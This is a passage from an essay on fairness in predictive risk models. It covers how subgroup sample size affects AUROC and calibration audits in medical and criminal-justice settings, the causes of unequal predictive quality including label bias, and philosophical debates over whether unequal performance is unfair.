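A group of 100 with the average reoffending rate has 34 reoffenders. If the AUROC is 0.70, the 95% interval is about 0.59 to 0.81 by a standard approximation, so the model could be barely useful for the group or quite good. Calibration is even harder to assess, because in a group this small an error would have to exceed ten percentage points to be detected with confidence. Lowering the minimum size would have included more minorities, but their intervals would have been even wider.

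### Depression in a national registry

The second study was much larger. For each year from 2000 to 2018, Petersen and colleagues took everyone in a national registry whom a medical practitioner had diagnosed with major depression that year, and an equal number of people without a diagnosis. They divided these people into two cohorts of about 240,000 each. They trained the model on one cohort and used a third of the other to calibrate it, leaving about 160,000 people to test it on. The model used only demographic information, such as age, income, education, marital status, whether the person lived alone and how often they had moved that year.

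The researchers formed groups by combining up to three traits, including age, gender, income, immigrant background and registered identification as LGBT. They kept the 886 groups with at least 2,000 people in the test set. Overall, the AUROC was again above 0.7 and the calibration error was below 0.01, but the AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups.

The 0.15 range in AUROC is too large to be due to chance. In a group of 2,000, half of them diagnosed, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.02 either way. With 886 groups, about 44 of the 95% intervals should miss the true value, so a small deviation in any single group is weak evidence of a real difference. But a range this wide means the model clearly fails Petersen and colleagues' standard for discriminative ability, unless an expert in the field considers such a gap acceptable.

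The calibration results are harder to interpret. The poorly calibrated groups tended to be small. This pattern may be real, since Petersen and colleagues calibrated the model on everyone together, and a small group has little influence on the result. But the bias from the bootstrap would produce the same pattern. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated group of 2,000 would have an apparent error of about 0.03, compared with less than 0.005 for the whole test set. A group's error has to be well above that of a perfectly calibrated group of the same size before we can conclude much about the model from it.

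The sampling also affects what the calibration figures mean. Half the people in the study had a diagnosis because the researchers selected them that way, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that an ordinary resident has a 50% chance of being diagnosed that year. A developer could convert the scores using the real rate. For example, if 2% of residents received a diagnosis each year, a score of 0.5 would become 0.02 and a score of 0.6 would become about 0.03, so an error of ten percentage points in the study would be an error of about one point in practice. The conversion keeps everyone in the same order, so it would not change the AUROCs.

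### Comparing the groups

Petersen and colleagues advise reporting a separate interval for each group, instead of differences, ratios or significance tests. This avoids using an arbitrary cut-off to label a model fair or unfair. But separate intervals do not directly show whether two groups differ. Suppose the AUROC is 0.70 in one group and 0.76 in another, each with a margin of 0.035. The intervals overlap, so a reader could easily conclude that the difference might be due to chance. Yet for two groups with no members in common, the margin for the difference is only about 0.05, so a gap of 0.06 is unlikely to be due to chance. Since the fairness standard is about similarity between groups, it would make sense to report an interval for the difference as well.

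### Melanoma models

Recent audits differ widely in how they handle group size. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examined the three best models from a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. On 10,982 images from the competition, 261 of them melanomas, the winning model had an AUROC of 0.951 for men and 0.946 for women. No difference between men and women of similar age was statistically significant for any of the three models.

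They also tested the models on 603 images from a New York hospital, which let them compare skin types. The images included 46 lesions on type I skin, the palest, and 22 on type IV, of which only three were melanomas. The winning model's AUROC for type IV was 0.947, the highest of any skin type, but that figure depends on how the model ranked those three melanomas. Among men, the second-placed model had an AUROC of 0.93 for type I and 0.81 for type II. This gap is large enough to matter clinically if it is real, but it was not statistically significant either (p = 0.09). With so few patients, the lack of significance is very weak evidence that the models work equally well across skin types.

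To assess calibration, Dominique and colleagues used Feng and colleagues' test for miscalibrated subgroups instead of binned error. The test simulates the results that a perfectly calibrated model would produce on the same data and checks whether the real results are more extreme. A small dataset therefore does not make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. The test rejected perfect calibration for the winning model on both datasets, and age was the trait most closely connected with the errors.

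However, the researchers set the tolerance to zero, so any departure from perfect calibration counted as a failure, and a large enough dataset will reveal a departure in any real model. The test also doesn't estimate the size of the error in each group, which is needed to decide whether groups are miscalibrated to similar degrees.

### Clinical audit frameworks

Two frameworks from 2026 offer hospitals a complete procedure for auditing risk models, and both measure calibration with plain binned error. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) require the calibration error to be at most 0.10 in every subgroup, except those with fewer than 30 patients. If a group of 30 has evenly spread scores and the auditor uses ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model will have an apparent error of about 0.18 on average. The average falls to 0.10 only when the group has about 100 patients. A hospital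 that followed this rule could reject a model because it had tested the model on too few people from a minority.

The framework also allows a gap of at most 0.05 between the highest and lowest AUROC in any set of groups. In records of 99,492 hospital patients with diabetes, the gap was 0.262. Each group's estimated AUROC is unbiased, but the gap between the highest and lowest tends to be too large, because chance has probably raised the highest estimate and reduced the lowest. Bellibatlu and colleagues partly guard against this with bootstrap intervals. If the interval for the gap includes 0.05, they call the result "inconclusive" and advise the hospital to collect more data.

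The other framework, by Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, was tested by its developers on synthetic patients with 16 diseases.

They divided the patients by 15 traits, such as income, insurance and race, and by three combinations of traits. This gave 78 groups with a median of 308 test patients. Fifty-four groups had fewer than 500 patients, and the smallest had 30.

Roy and colleagues checked whether their calibration results depended on how they binned the scores. The average error was 0.069 with equal-width bins and 0.076 with equal-count bins, and both methods ranked the groups in almost the same order. The researchers concluded that the choice of bins had not produced their findings. But both methods have the same upward bias in small groups, so their agreement cannot rule out that bias as the cause. In a group of 308 with evenly spread scores, ten bins give an apparent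 error of about 0.06 by chance alone, which is most of the average error they measured.

They treat error rates more carefully. For each trait, they calculated the smallest gap in error rates that the audit could reliably detect, given the number of positives in the smallest group. For age, the largest gap was 0.113, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 0.329 or more. The age gap was not significant for any disease, and Roy and colleagues rightly say that this is no evidence that the model treats age groups alike. For 12 of the 15 traits, there was too little data to reliably detect gaps of the size observed. The same calculation would be useful for calibration and AUROC, because it would show whether an audit that found no significant gap had enough data to detect one.

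Individual studies often give less information. *Multimodal Survival Modeling and Fairness-Aware Clinical Machine Learning* (Khatibi, 2026) reports "stable discrimination" across age groups, tumour types and menopausal status for a model of five-year breast cancer survival. The test set had 380 patients, about 82 of whom died within five years, so a subgroup with a tenth of the patients would have about eight deaths. The methods section mentions a minimum subgroup size without giving the number.

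### Signed errors and searching for subgroups

An auditor can avoid the upward bias by keeping the sign of the error, subtracting a group's average score from the share of its members who have the outcome. For a calibrated model, this difference averages zero in a group of any size, because chance makes it too low as often as too high. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports this signed difference for each group alongside the usual 15-bin error. The difference also shows the direction of the error, but it can be zero for a model that overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones.

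Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, use signed errors to search for badly served groups that nobody has listed in advance. Their "unfairness tree" tests whether the gap between outcomes and scores varies with each available trait. It shuffles the pairs of outcomes and scores among the patients 500 times to find out how much variation chance would produce. If a trait passes the test after an adjustment for the number of traits tried, the method splits the patients at the point where the discrepancy is greatest, then repeats the process within each part.

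The shuffled data include as many patients as the real data, so a small sample does not by itself produce a false alarm. In simulations with 1,000 to 100,000 patients, the false alarm rate was close to the intended level. When applied to six models that predict death after a heart attack, the method repeatedly found differences connected with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

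The estimated size of a discrepancy in a group found this way is less reliable than the finding that a discrepancy exists. The method chooses the split that makes the discrepancy look largest, so the estimate tends to be too high, especially in a small group. Neher and Wolfson recommend checking the groups on independent data and testing whether the pattern holds without the smallest.

If doctors use a model to decide whom to treat, and the treatment works, fewer of the high-risk patients will have the outcome. The model will then seem to overestimate risk, and more so in groups that receive more treatment. A larger test set would not solve this problem, so the unfairness tree compares the scores with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. That estimate requires data on the factors that influenced the doctors' decisions.

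### What the guidelines require

According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, an American federal rule known as HTI-1 requires clinical decision support tools to show clinicians how well the tools perform in different subgroups. Reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI (for studies of prediction models) and FUTURE-AI (for trustworthy medical AI in general) also call for evidence about performance but do not prescribe particular tests or pass marks. Experts in each field are left to choose the pass mark, but they can do so only if the report gives the number of people and positives in each group, an interval for each estimate, and a calibration measure that accounts for group size.

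## Why predictions are worse for some groups

The depression model separated people much better in some groups than in others. An audit can find such a gap without explaining it, and the remedy depends on the cause. More patient records may help a group that has hardly any members in the training data, where a better blood test would do little. They will not help if the existing blood test is uninformative for the group. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), the same four researchers who proposed the fairness standard, sorted out the possible causes in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*. They adapted a formula that Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) had used in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* to break down differences in error between groups.

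### Three parts of a prediction error

A score depends partly on which people happened to be in the training data. Had the developers drawn a different sample, the same method would have given the same patient a somewhat different score. Suppose a patient's true risk, given their inputs and their group, is p. Let R be the score that results from one randomly drawn training set, and M the average score over all such sets. The expected squared error is then

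E[(R − Y)²] = (M − p)² + E[(R − M)²] + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared estimator bias, which measures how far the method's average score is from the true risk and has nothing to do with prejudice. Estimator variance, E[(R − M)²], measures how much the score varies from one training set to another. The remaining term, p(1 − p), is the irreducible error, the part of the Brier penalty that remains even when the score equals the true risk. If p is 0.3, and half of all training sets lead to a score of 0.3 and half to 0.5, the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.01 and the irreducible error is 0.21. Averaging each term over a group's members splits the group's error in the same way.

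More training cases reduce the variance and, in some circumstances, the bias. They never reduce the irreducible error, which falls only if somebody measures something new. Chen and colleagues trained models on growing samples of American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that even with unlimited data, gaps of about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates would remain.

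Developers can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled data, but the other two parts are harder to separate. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that researchers define both by comparison with the best possible classifier, which they usually do not have.

Irreducible error limits discriminative ability but never causes miscalibration, since scores equal to the true risk are calibrated in every group. If the recorded outcomes are correct, a real gap in calibration means that a model using the same inputs and each person's group could have predicted risk better. A gap in AUROC may mean the same, or it may mean that the inputs are less informative about one group than about another.

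Like the Brier score, irreducible error depends on the base rate and is small whenever the outcome is rare, so it doesn't cleanly measure how hard a group is to predict. Using one method on the census data, Chen and colleagues estimated that even the best classifier would be wrong about 10–19% of men and 4–7% of women. They thought this difference might contribute substantially to the model's higher error rate for men. But outside managerial jobs, 26% of the men and 9% of the women earned more than $50,000, so guessing that nobody did would produce those same error rates. Much of the difference in irreducible error may therefore come from the men's higher incomes, and it is weak evidence of how well the inputs separate high earners from low earners within either sex.

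### Too few cases, or a different rule

Being a minority in the training data can harm a group when the rule linking inputs to outcomes differs between groups. If the same rule holds for everyone, the model can learn it from the majority's records and apply it to the minority.

Suppose patients with a certain symptom have a 30% risk of disease if they belong to the majority and a 10% risk if they belong to a minority, and the minority makes up a tenth of these patients. A model that cannot distinguish the groups will learn the average risk, 28%, which is 2 points too low for the majority and 18 points too high for the minority. Collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions would not change either error. With equal numbers from each group, the model would learn 20% and be wrong by 10 points for both. Rebalancing the data shifts the estimator bias from one group towards the other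 but does not remove it.

A model that can tell the groups apart avoids this bias, but its score for the minority is then based on few cases. With 50 minority patients who have the symptom, the estimate would typically be off by about 4 points due to chance, compared with 0.4 points with 5,000 patients. Collecting more cases from the group helps most in this situation.

The best-known evidence on representation comes from chest X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise 14 diseases and varied the proportion of women in the training images. Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when the minority sex made up a quarter of the training images, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Models trained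 on balanced data performed about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone.

In an earlier study of Alzheimer's disease, however, Petersen and colleagues raised the share of women among the brain scans while keeping the total fixed, and predictions improved slightly for both women and men. They suggest that this can happen when the relationship between inputs and outcome is much the same in both groups, but one group's examples are less noisy and therefore more informative. A group can then benefit from having fewer of its own members in the training data.

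### Noisier measurements, unmeasured causes and similar people

When a blood test is more informative for one group than for another, as in the earlier example, the reason may be that its readings are noisier in the second group. Suppose such a test averages 0 in healthy people and 2 in people with a disease, half of each group has the disease, and the readings vary around these averages in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gap between a random ill person's reading and a random healthy person's averages 2, with a standard deviation of σ√2. The AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive:

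AUROC = Φ(2 / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If σ is 1 in group A, the AUROC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. If σ is 2 in group B, it is Φ(0.71), or 0.76.

Both models can be optimal, with every score equal to the true risk. For a reading of 2, that risk is 88% in group A and 62% in group B, because a high reading is weaker evidence when readings vary more. Adding a million patients to the training data would leave group B's AUROC at 0.76. Averaging four readings from each patient would halve the noise and raise the AUROC to 0.92, if the errors in the readings were independent.

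Many medical measurements are noisier for some patients. Petersen and colleagues mention abdominal ultrasound and recordings of muscle activity, which are lower quality in obese patients. Differences in care can have the same effect if one group typically sees a doctor at a different stage of disease or is scanned on different equipment. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) adds that dense breast tissue can make cancer harder to diagnose, which could look like a racial gap if density differs between racial groups.

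Unmeasured causes also limit how accurate a model can be. Hormone levels matter in many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women, so a model that lacks them will often be less accurate for women. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once, which can obscure the one being predicted.

Sometimes the measurement is missing altogether. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) simulated 10,100 patients, 100 of them from a marginalised group, and deleted test results in patterns that imitated real causes of missing data, such as poor access to care. They compared common ways of filling the gaps. When poor access was the cause, two methods had similar AUROCs for the whole population but differed by 0.1 for the marginalised group. The method that used group membership was better in that case, but worse when the gaps came from testing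 guidelines designed for other patients. Developers who compare methods only by overall performance would miss both differences.

A group can also be hard to predict because its members have similar risks. Suppose half the people in one group have a true risk of 5% and half have 45%, while in another group the figures are 20% and 30%. The base rate is 25% in both, but a perfect estimate of everyone's risk gives an AUROC of 0.77 in the first and 0.57 in the second. This might happen if a model relied on age and the first group included adults of all ages, while the second included only people in their seventies. Measuring age more precisely would not help, and a new test would help only if it picked up differences in risk that age does not capture.

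### The chest X-ray puzzle

Underrepresentation cannot explain one of Larrazabal and colleagues' results. For some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men. Petersen and colleagues proposed that breast tissue might be the reason, since it obscures part of the lungs and so makes women's X-rays noisier.

Petersen and Feragen soon helped to test this explanation, and the results counted against it. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) used the same two public collections of X-rays but took only one image per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred. Pneumothorax models did better on men in the collection from the American National Institutes of Health (NIH), whatever the mix of sexes in the training data, but better on women in CheXpert.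 If anatomy explained the difference, the models should have done better on the same sex in both collections.

Weng and colleagues also cropped out the bottom two fifths of each image, which removed the breasts. The gap remained, although overall performance fell slightly. Cropping also removes part of the lungs, so this test is weaker evidence than the reversal between collections. When the researchers trained models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only on the NIH images, regardless of the training collection. This suggests that the cause lies in the NIH patients, images or labels, and the researchers found signs that many images labelled "no finding" did show disease.

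Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, a tube that removes the air and is visible on an X-ray. According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models were more likely to classify patients without a drain as free of pneumothorax, and they did worst on ill patients without drains and healthy patients with them. A model that recognises drains can have a high AUROC but do poorly on patients who have not yet been diagnosed. If drains are more common among the ill men than the ill women in a dataset, the model will also seem better at diagnosing men.

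### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Everything so far assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose that doctors record every case of a disease in group A but miss half the cases in group B, whatever the patient's symptoms. If a patient in group B has a true risk of 40%, a model that can distinguish the groups will predict a risk of 20%. That prediction will look perfectly calibrated in an audit, because 20% of such patients have a recorded diagnosis. The test set contains the same error as the training set, so adding data to either only makes the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

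Petersen and colleagues contrast label bias with completely random errors in the labels. A model trained on labels with random errors can still learn to distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, though the errors make its test results look worse than they should. Random errors distort risk scores more. If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, a true risk of 50% still looks like 50%, but a true risk of 1% looks like 11%, so a clinic that treats everyone above 10% would treat nearly everybody.

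A well-known case of label bias involved a commercial tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The tool did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care over the following year, on the plausible assumption that sicker patients cost more.

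The score was well calibrated for cost. Among patients with mid-range scores, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the score badly understated how ill Black patients were compared with white patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this difference to spending, since Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. They suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' behaviour all reduce the care Black patients receive.

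To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The percentage of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was still reasonably good at finding expensive patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer worked with the researchers to predict a combination of cost and health instead,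 which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

When the outcome a model predicts is biased, predicting it more accurately can do more harm. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) compares a new model, Franklin, with an established formula for predicting the costs of people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Franklin is more accurate for every racial group and most accurate for Hispanic people. It places 22.9% of Hispanic, 15.8% of Black and 8.8% of white beneficiaries in the tenth with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 12.2%, 10.1% and 9.6% under the old formula, and the new figures are close to actual spending. This makes Franklin better for forecasting spending. But people who can't get an appointment have low costs, as healthy people do, so a hospital that used such a model to find patients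 in need could overlook more people who lack access to care than it would with the old formula.

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the label bias only because they also had diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results.

### Matching remedies to causes

Petersen and colleagues recommend checking the labels first, because the other diagnoses depend on them. The table follows their suggestions, with some simplification.

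| Cause | Effect | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases from the group | High estimator variance | More cases from the group, a less flexible model |
| A different rule linking inputs to outcome | Estimator bias | A group-specific model, additional inputs that account for the difference |
| A model too simple for the true pattern | Estimator bias | A more flexible model |
| Noisy inputs or unmeasured causes | High irreducible error | Better or additional measurements |
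| Label bias | Estimator bias that the audit may miss | Corrected labels, a different outcome |

A drawback of group-specific models is that each is trained on data from fewer people. When Chen and colleagues tried separate models in preliminary tests, error rates rose in both groups. Separate models make sense when the predictors relate to the outcome very differently in each group and each group has plenty of data.

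Chen and colleagues prove that if irreducible error differs between two groups, no model can equalise their expected error without new information or extra bias or variance. Adjusting the algorithm can then produce equality only by making predictions worse for the group that has the better ones. They suggest finding the subgroups where the gap is largest and collecting more information about the people in them. In the census data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women in managerial jobs but only 16% of high-earning men in such jobs. Women's managerial jobs may be more varied than the single category implies, in which case recording them in more detail could help.

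Better labels can also narrow the gap between groups. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of skin disease in which researchers continued training their models on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, which greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colours. The improvement came from more reliable diagnoses, not just from more images.

### Group membership as an input

The simplest input to add is often group membership. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden imagines two rooms of people who each hold an unlabelled, biased coin. Every coin in room A lands heads 10% of the time, and every coin in room B lands heads 30% of the time. The only scores that are calibrated within both rooms are 0.1 for room A and 0.3 for room B, so the predictor has to use room membership. Some people think fairness forbids using group membership, which conflicts with requiring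 calibration within both rooms. Hedden suggests that this conflict might be a real dilemma, but if one requirement must be dropped, he would drop the ban. He also notes that the conflict is often a reason to get more information, such as labels on the coins, which would make room membership irrelevant.

Doctors face this choice with race. A widely used American equation for kidney function once gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay referral for a transplant. Specialist societies recommended a version without race in 2021. Critics worry that race adjustments move Black patients into lower-risk categories and so reduce their access to care.

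*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes a risk model that underestimated Black participants' risk when it left out race. Family history, a common input to risk models, was recorded less completely for Black participants, so having no recorded family history was weaker evidence of low risk for them. Adding race improved calibration and raised Black participants' share of the highest-scoring half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%. This result does not settle whether other models should include race, because the effect depends on what is wrong with the data.

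Adding group membership to a model helps when the inputs mean different things in different groups and the outcome is recorded accurately. It can do harm when doctors record the outcome badly. In the example in which doctors miss half of group B's cases, a model that couldn't distinguish two groups of equal size would give everyone with a true risk of 0.4 a score of 0.3. Adding group membership would lower group B's score to 0.2, even further from the true risk. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of inputs matters when the outcome is a flawed proxy, using the care programmes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Distance from the nearest clinic, for instance, might improve a prediction of costs because it identifies people who go without care.

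Courts also raise a legal difficulty for models that weigh the same facts differently for Black and white defendants. Purves and Davis (2023) discuss such models in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* In their example, a drug conviction adds two points to a white defendant's score but only one to a Black defendant's, because police disproportionately target Black Americans for drug arrests. With two drug convictions and six other points, a white defendant would score 10 and a Black defendant 8, so only the white defendant would reach a high-risk threshold of 10.

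Hellman argued that this use of race does not amount to unequal treatment in American law, partly because race affects the result only remotely, by determining which other facts count. Purves and Davis reply that race accounts for the whole difference between these two defendants, so its effect is about as direct as it could be. They still find separate weights easier to justify than separate thresholds. Weights that make predictions more accurate in both groups can lower the false positive rate in both, whereas if only Black defendants had a higher threshold, every white defendant would have a reason to prefer that threshold to their own. Whether separate weights make predictions more accurate depends on which outcome the model is trained to predict. If police also rearrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, a model trained on rearrests may not discount their earlier convictions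 enough.

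## Whether unequal predictive quality is unfair

A model can predict worse for one group even after its developers have checked the labels, collected plenty of records and added every useful input. Petersen and colleagues would still call such a model unfair, because their second requirement is similar discriminative ability in every group. The most serious objection to this is a coin example in Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*.

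### Labelled coins in two rooms

Forty people each get a coin at random and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Some coins favour heads and some favour tails, and each is labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. Everyone will toss their coin once. The predictor uses the number on each person's label as their risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

Hedden supposes that the rooms turn out as in the table and that coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, so 9 of the 12 coins labelled 0.75 land heads.

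| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.156 | 0.24 |

The last two rows follow from Hedden's numbers. Room A has 100 pairs of one person whose coin lands heads and one whose coin lands tails. The person with heads has the higher score in 63 of these pairs and the same score in 34. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (63 + 17)/100, or 0.80.

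Hedden calls this predictor perfectly fair. It ignores which room a person is in, it relies on the one fact that obviously matters, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Yet of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden lists, it satisfies only calibration within groups. The two rooms have equal base rates, so base rates cannot explain the violations. The predictor does better in room A because the coins there have chances of heads further from 0.5, which makes their flips easier to predict.

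Hedden's list does not include equal AUROC, but the same reasoning applies to it. If the predictor is fair, then fairness does not require equal discriminative ability.

The coin example also makes the problem that the blood test raised for the 2023 argument more serious. Every score equals the person's true risk, so the predictor fully achieves the aim of risk modelling in both rooms, yet it fails the second requirement. A better blood test might have closed the gap between the two groups of patients, but with the coins there is nothing left to measure. Petersen and colleagues cite Hedden's paper in support of calibration and of judging models apart from decisions, but they do not discuss what the coin example implies for discriminative ability.

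One of their possible replies relies on their wording. They call a model fair "if" it provides similar epistemic value to all groups. Read literally, this makes similarity sufficient for fairness, and the coin example shows only that it is not necessary. But they also write that epistemic value "fundamentally" determines a model's fairness, which rules out a fair model with very unequal value.

Another reply is that Hedden asks whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to, while Petersen and colleagues compare whole groups. A group might be badly served even though nobody in it is treated differently for being a member. Hedden doubts that we owe fairness to groups as well as to individuals, and sees no unfairness of any kind in the example. It is hard to disagree, since people in room B get less informative scores only because their coins are less predictable.

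Hedden allows that violating one of the criteria may be evidence of unfairness. On this view, a gap in AUROC is a good reason to examine the labels, the data and the inputs, but is not itself unfair.

### Judging people by other people's records

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's verdict about the coins but deny that it applies to most real models. You can find a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. The developers of a tool like COMPAS can't observe a thousand releases of the same defendant, so they have to use data about other defendants. The paper is right that, logically, a criterion could be unnecessary when predictions come from a person's own record but necessary when they come from other people's.

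Viganò and colleagues also argue that the difference matters morally. Suppose one insurer sets a driver's premium using only that driver's record, and another uses the accident records of people of the same age and gender. The second insurer may charge a careful driver more because other people drive badly. Many philosophers and legal scholars think there is a duty to treat people as individuals, and Viganò and colleagues think the second insurer violates it.

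The duty is not absolute. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about a patient's race if this makes the patient more likely to survive. But predictions from other people's data need a justification, and good overall results may not be enough. It may also matter that the harm from wrong classifications falls proportionately on different groups. If so, a criterion such as equal error rates could be a condition of fairness after all. Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which criterion that would be, and conclude only that the coin example gives data scientists no reason to disregard the criteria.

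This reply overlooks another version of the example, in which Hedden takes any behaviour, such as reoffending, and any perfectly calibrated algorithm that predicts it, and assigns the people to rooms at random. The algorithm could rely entirely on other people's records and, if the rooms happened to differ, could predict much worse for room B. It still would not treat anyone unfairly based on their room. So equal predictive quality is not necessary for this kind of prediction either, at least when the groups are arbitrary.

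Predictions based only on a person's own record would not be equally good for everyone. An insurer using only driving records would know far more about a driver with forty years on the road than about one who passed the test last month. The proportionality condition is about harm from misclassification, so it supports equal error rates more than equal AUROC.

A more important difference between the random rooms and race or sex is that nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and being there has no effect on the coin a person holds, as Hedden points out. If unequal predictions are unfair only between some kinds of groups, a theory of fairness should explain which ones and why.

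### Predictive justice

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for systematically advantaged ones. They present this as a moral standard for the predictions themselves, separate from the standards for decisions.

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.80 for an advantaged group and 0.70 for a disadvantaged one. The current model would presumably be unjust if its developers could raise the second figure to 0.76 by letting the first fall to 0.79, but it might not be if the same improvement would reduce the first to 0.60. What counts as a disproportionate loss is a matter of judgement. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), which is about EU discrimination law, points out that developers may well be able to find a model that is more accurate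 for a protected group without any loss of accuracy for everyone else.

Lazar and Stone start from the empirical claim that people tend to build instruments, datasets and models around advantaged groups, treating those groups as the normal case. For instance, exam supervision software works worse on darker skin partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the default. Such tools result from injustice and help sustain it, so developers have a reason to put disadvantaged groups first, both to remedy past wrongs and to avoid contributing to new ones.

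They also think that predictive injustice comes in degrees. It is worse if the gap was easier to avoid or has an objectionable cause, such as training data from an unjust past. It is also worse when a state or a large technology company endorses an unjust model than when an individual or a small contractor does.

On this theory, Hedden's predictor is not unjust. An innocent statistical fact fully explains the difference between the rooms, there is no history of injustice, and nothing is at stake. But Lazar and Stone think our judgement changes as we add stakes and a history of injustice. Suppose people play the game repeatedly with the same coins and get a dollar whenever the predictor is right about them. After 100 rounds, people in room A will have about $80 each on average, and people in room B about $60. This begins to seem unfair, and more so if people are in room B because of past mistreatment.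 Lazar and Stone conclude that an abstract example can leave out the features that make unequal performance unjust.

They are right that these features matter, but it is less clear that the features make the *predictor* unjust. Even in the repeated game, nobody could improve the predictor's accuracy for room B, so the predictor still meets their standard. The fault would lie with whoever handed out the coins or set the payoffs. Hedden had also considered adding payoffs and thought the predictor would remain fair.

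When something is at stake, a lack of information about a group can disadvantage it. In *Bayesian Injustice*, Dorst imagines two buckets of 100 coins with the same proportion of coins biased towards heads. A gambler has more information about the coins in one bucket, which Dorst calls more "legible". If the gambler can bet on only ten coins, he will almost certainly choose all ten from that bucket. Dorst applies this to graduate admissions. The same thing happens in Hedden's rooms if there are 12 prizes for the people most likely to toss heads. All 12 go to room A, although ten people in each room will toss heads. But if the 12 people with the highest scores went to jail instead, room B would be better off, as in the earlier bail example.

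Predictive justice handles some cases better than equal epistemic value does. The zip-code lender described earlier passes a comparison of the two groups, but its model is unjust because the lender could have made better predictions about Black applicants without making worse ones about white applicants. The blood test that works better for one group is unjust only if the other group is disadvantaged and somebody could do better for that group. Predictive justice is harder to audit, because the auditor has to know what the developers could have achieved as well as what they did achieve.

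The theory is deliberately one-sided. If a model predicts worse for an advantaged group and its developers could easily fix this, they may be careless, but under the theory they have not committed a predictive injustice.

Lazar and Stone offer another reason to judge predictions apart from decisions. A judge who detains someone because of a high score is using the prediction to justify the decision. If we had to evaluate the decision before we could tell whether the prediction was acceptable, the justification would be circular. They add that developers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process.

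### Two ways to send out patrols

Unequal performance may not be the only thing that makes a prediction unjust. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two systems for deciding where to send police patrols. One forecasts crime from historical crime data. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and sends officers to the area. Both systems send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods, because segregation and disinvestment have made violent crime more common there. Innocent residents of those neighbourhoods therefore face more mistaken stops and arrests under either system, but the forecasts seem less fair than the cameras.

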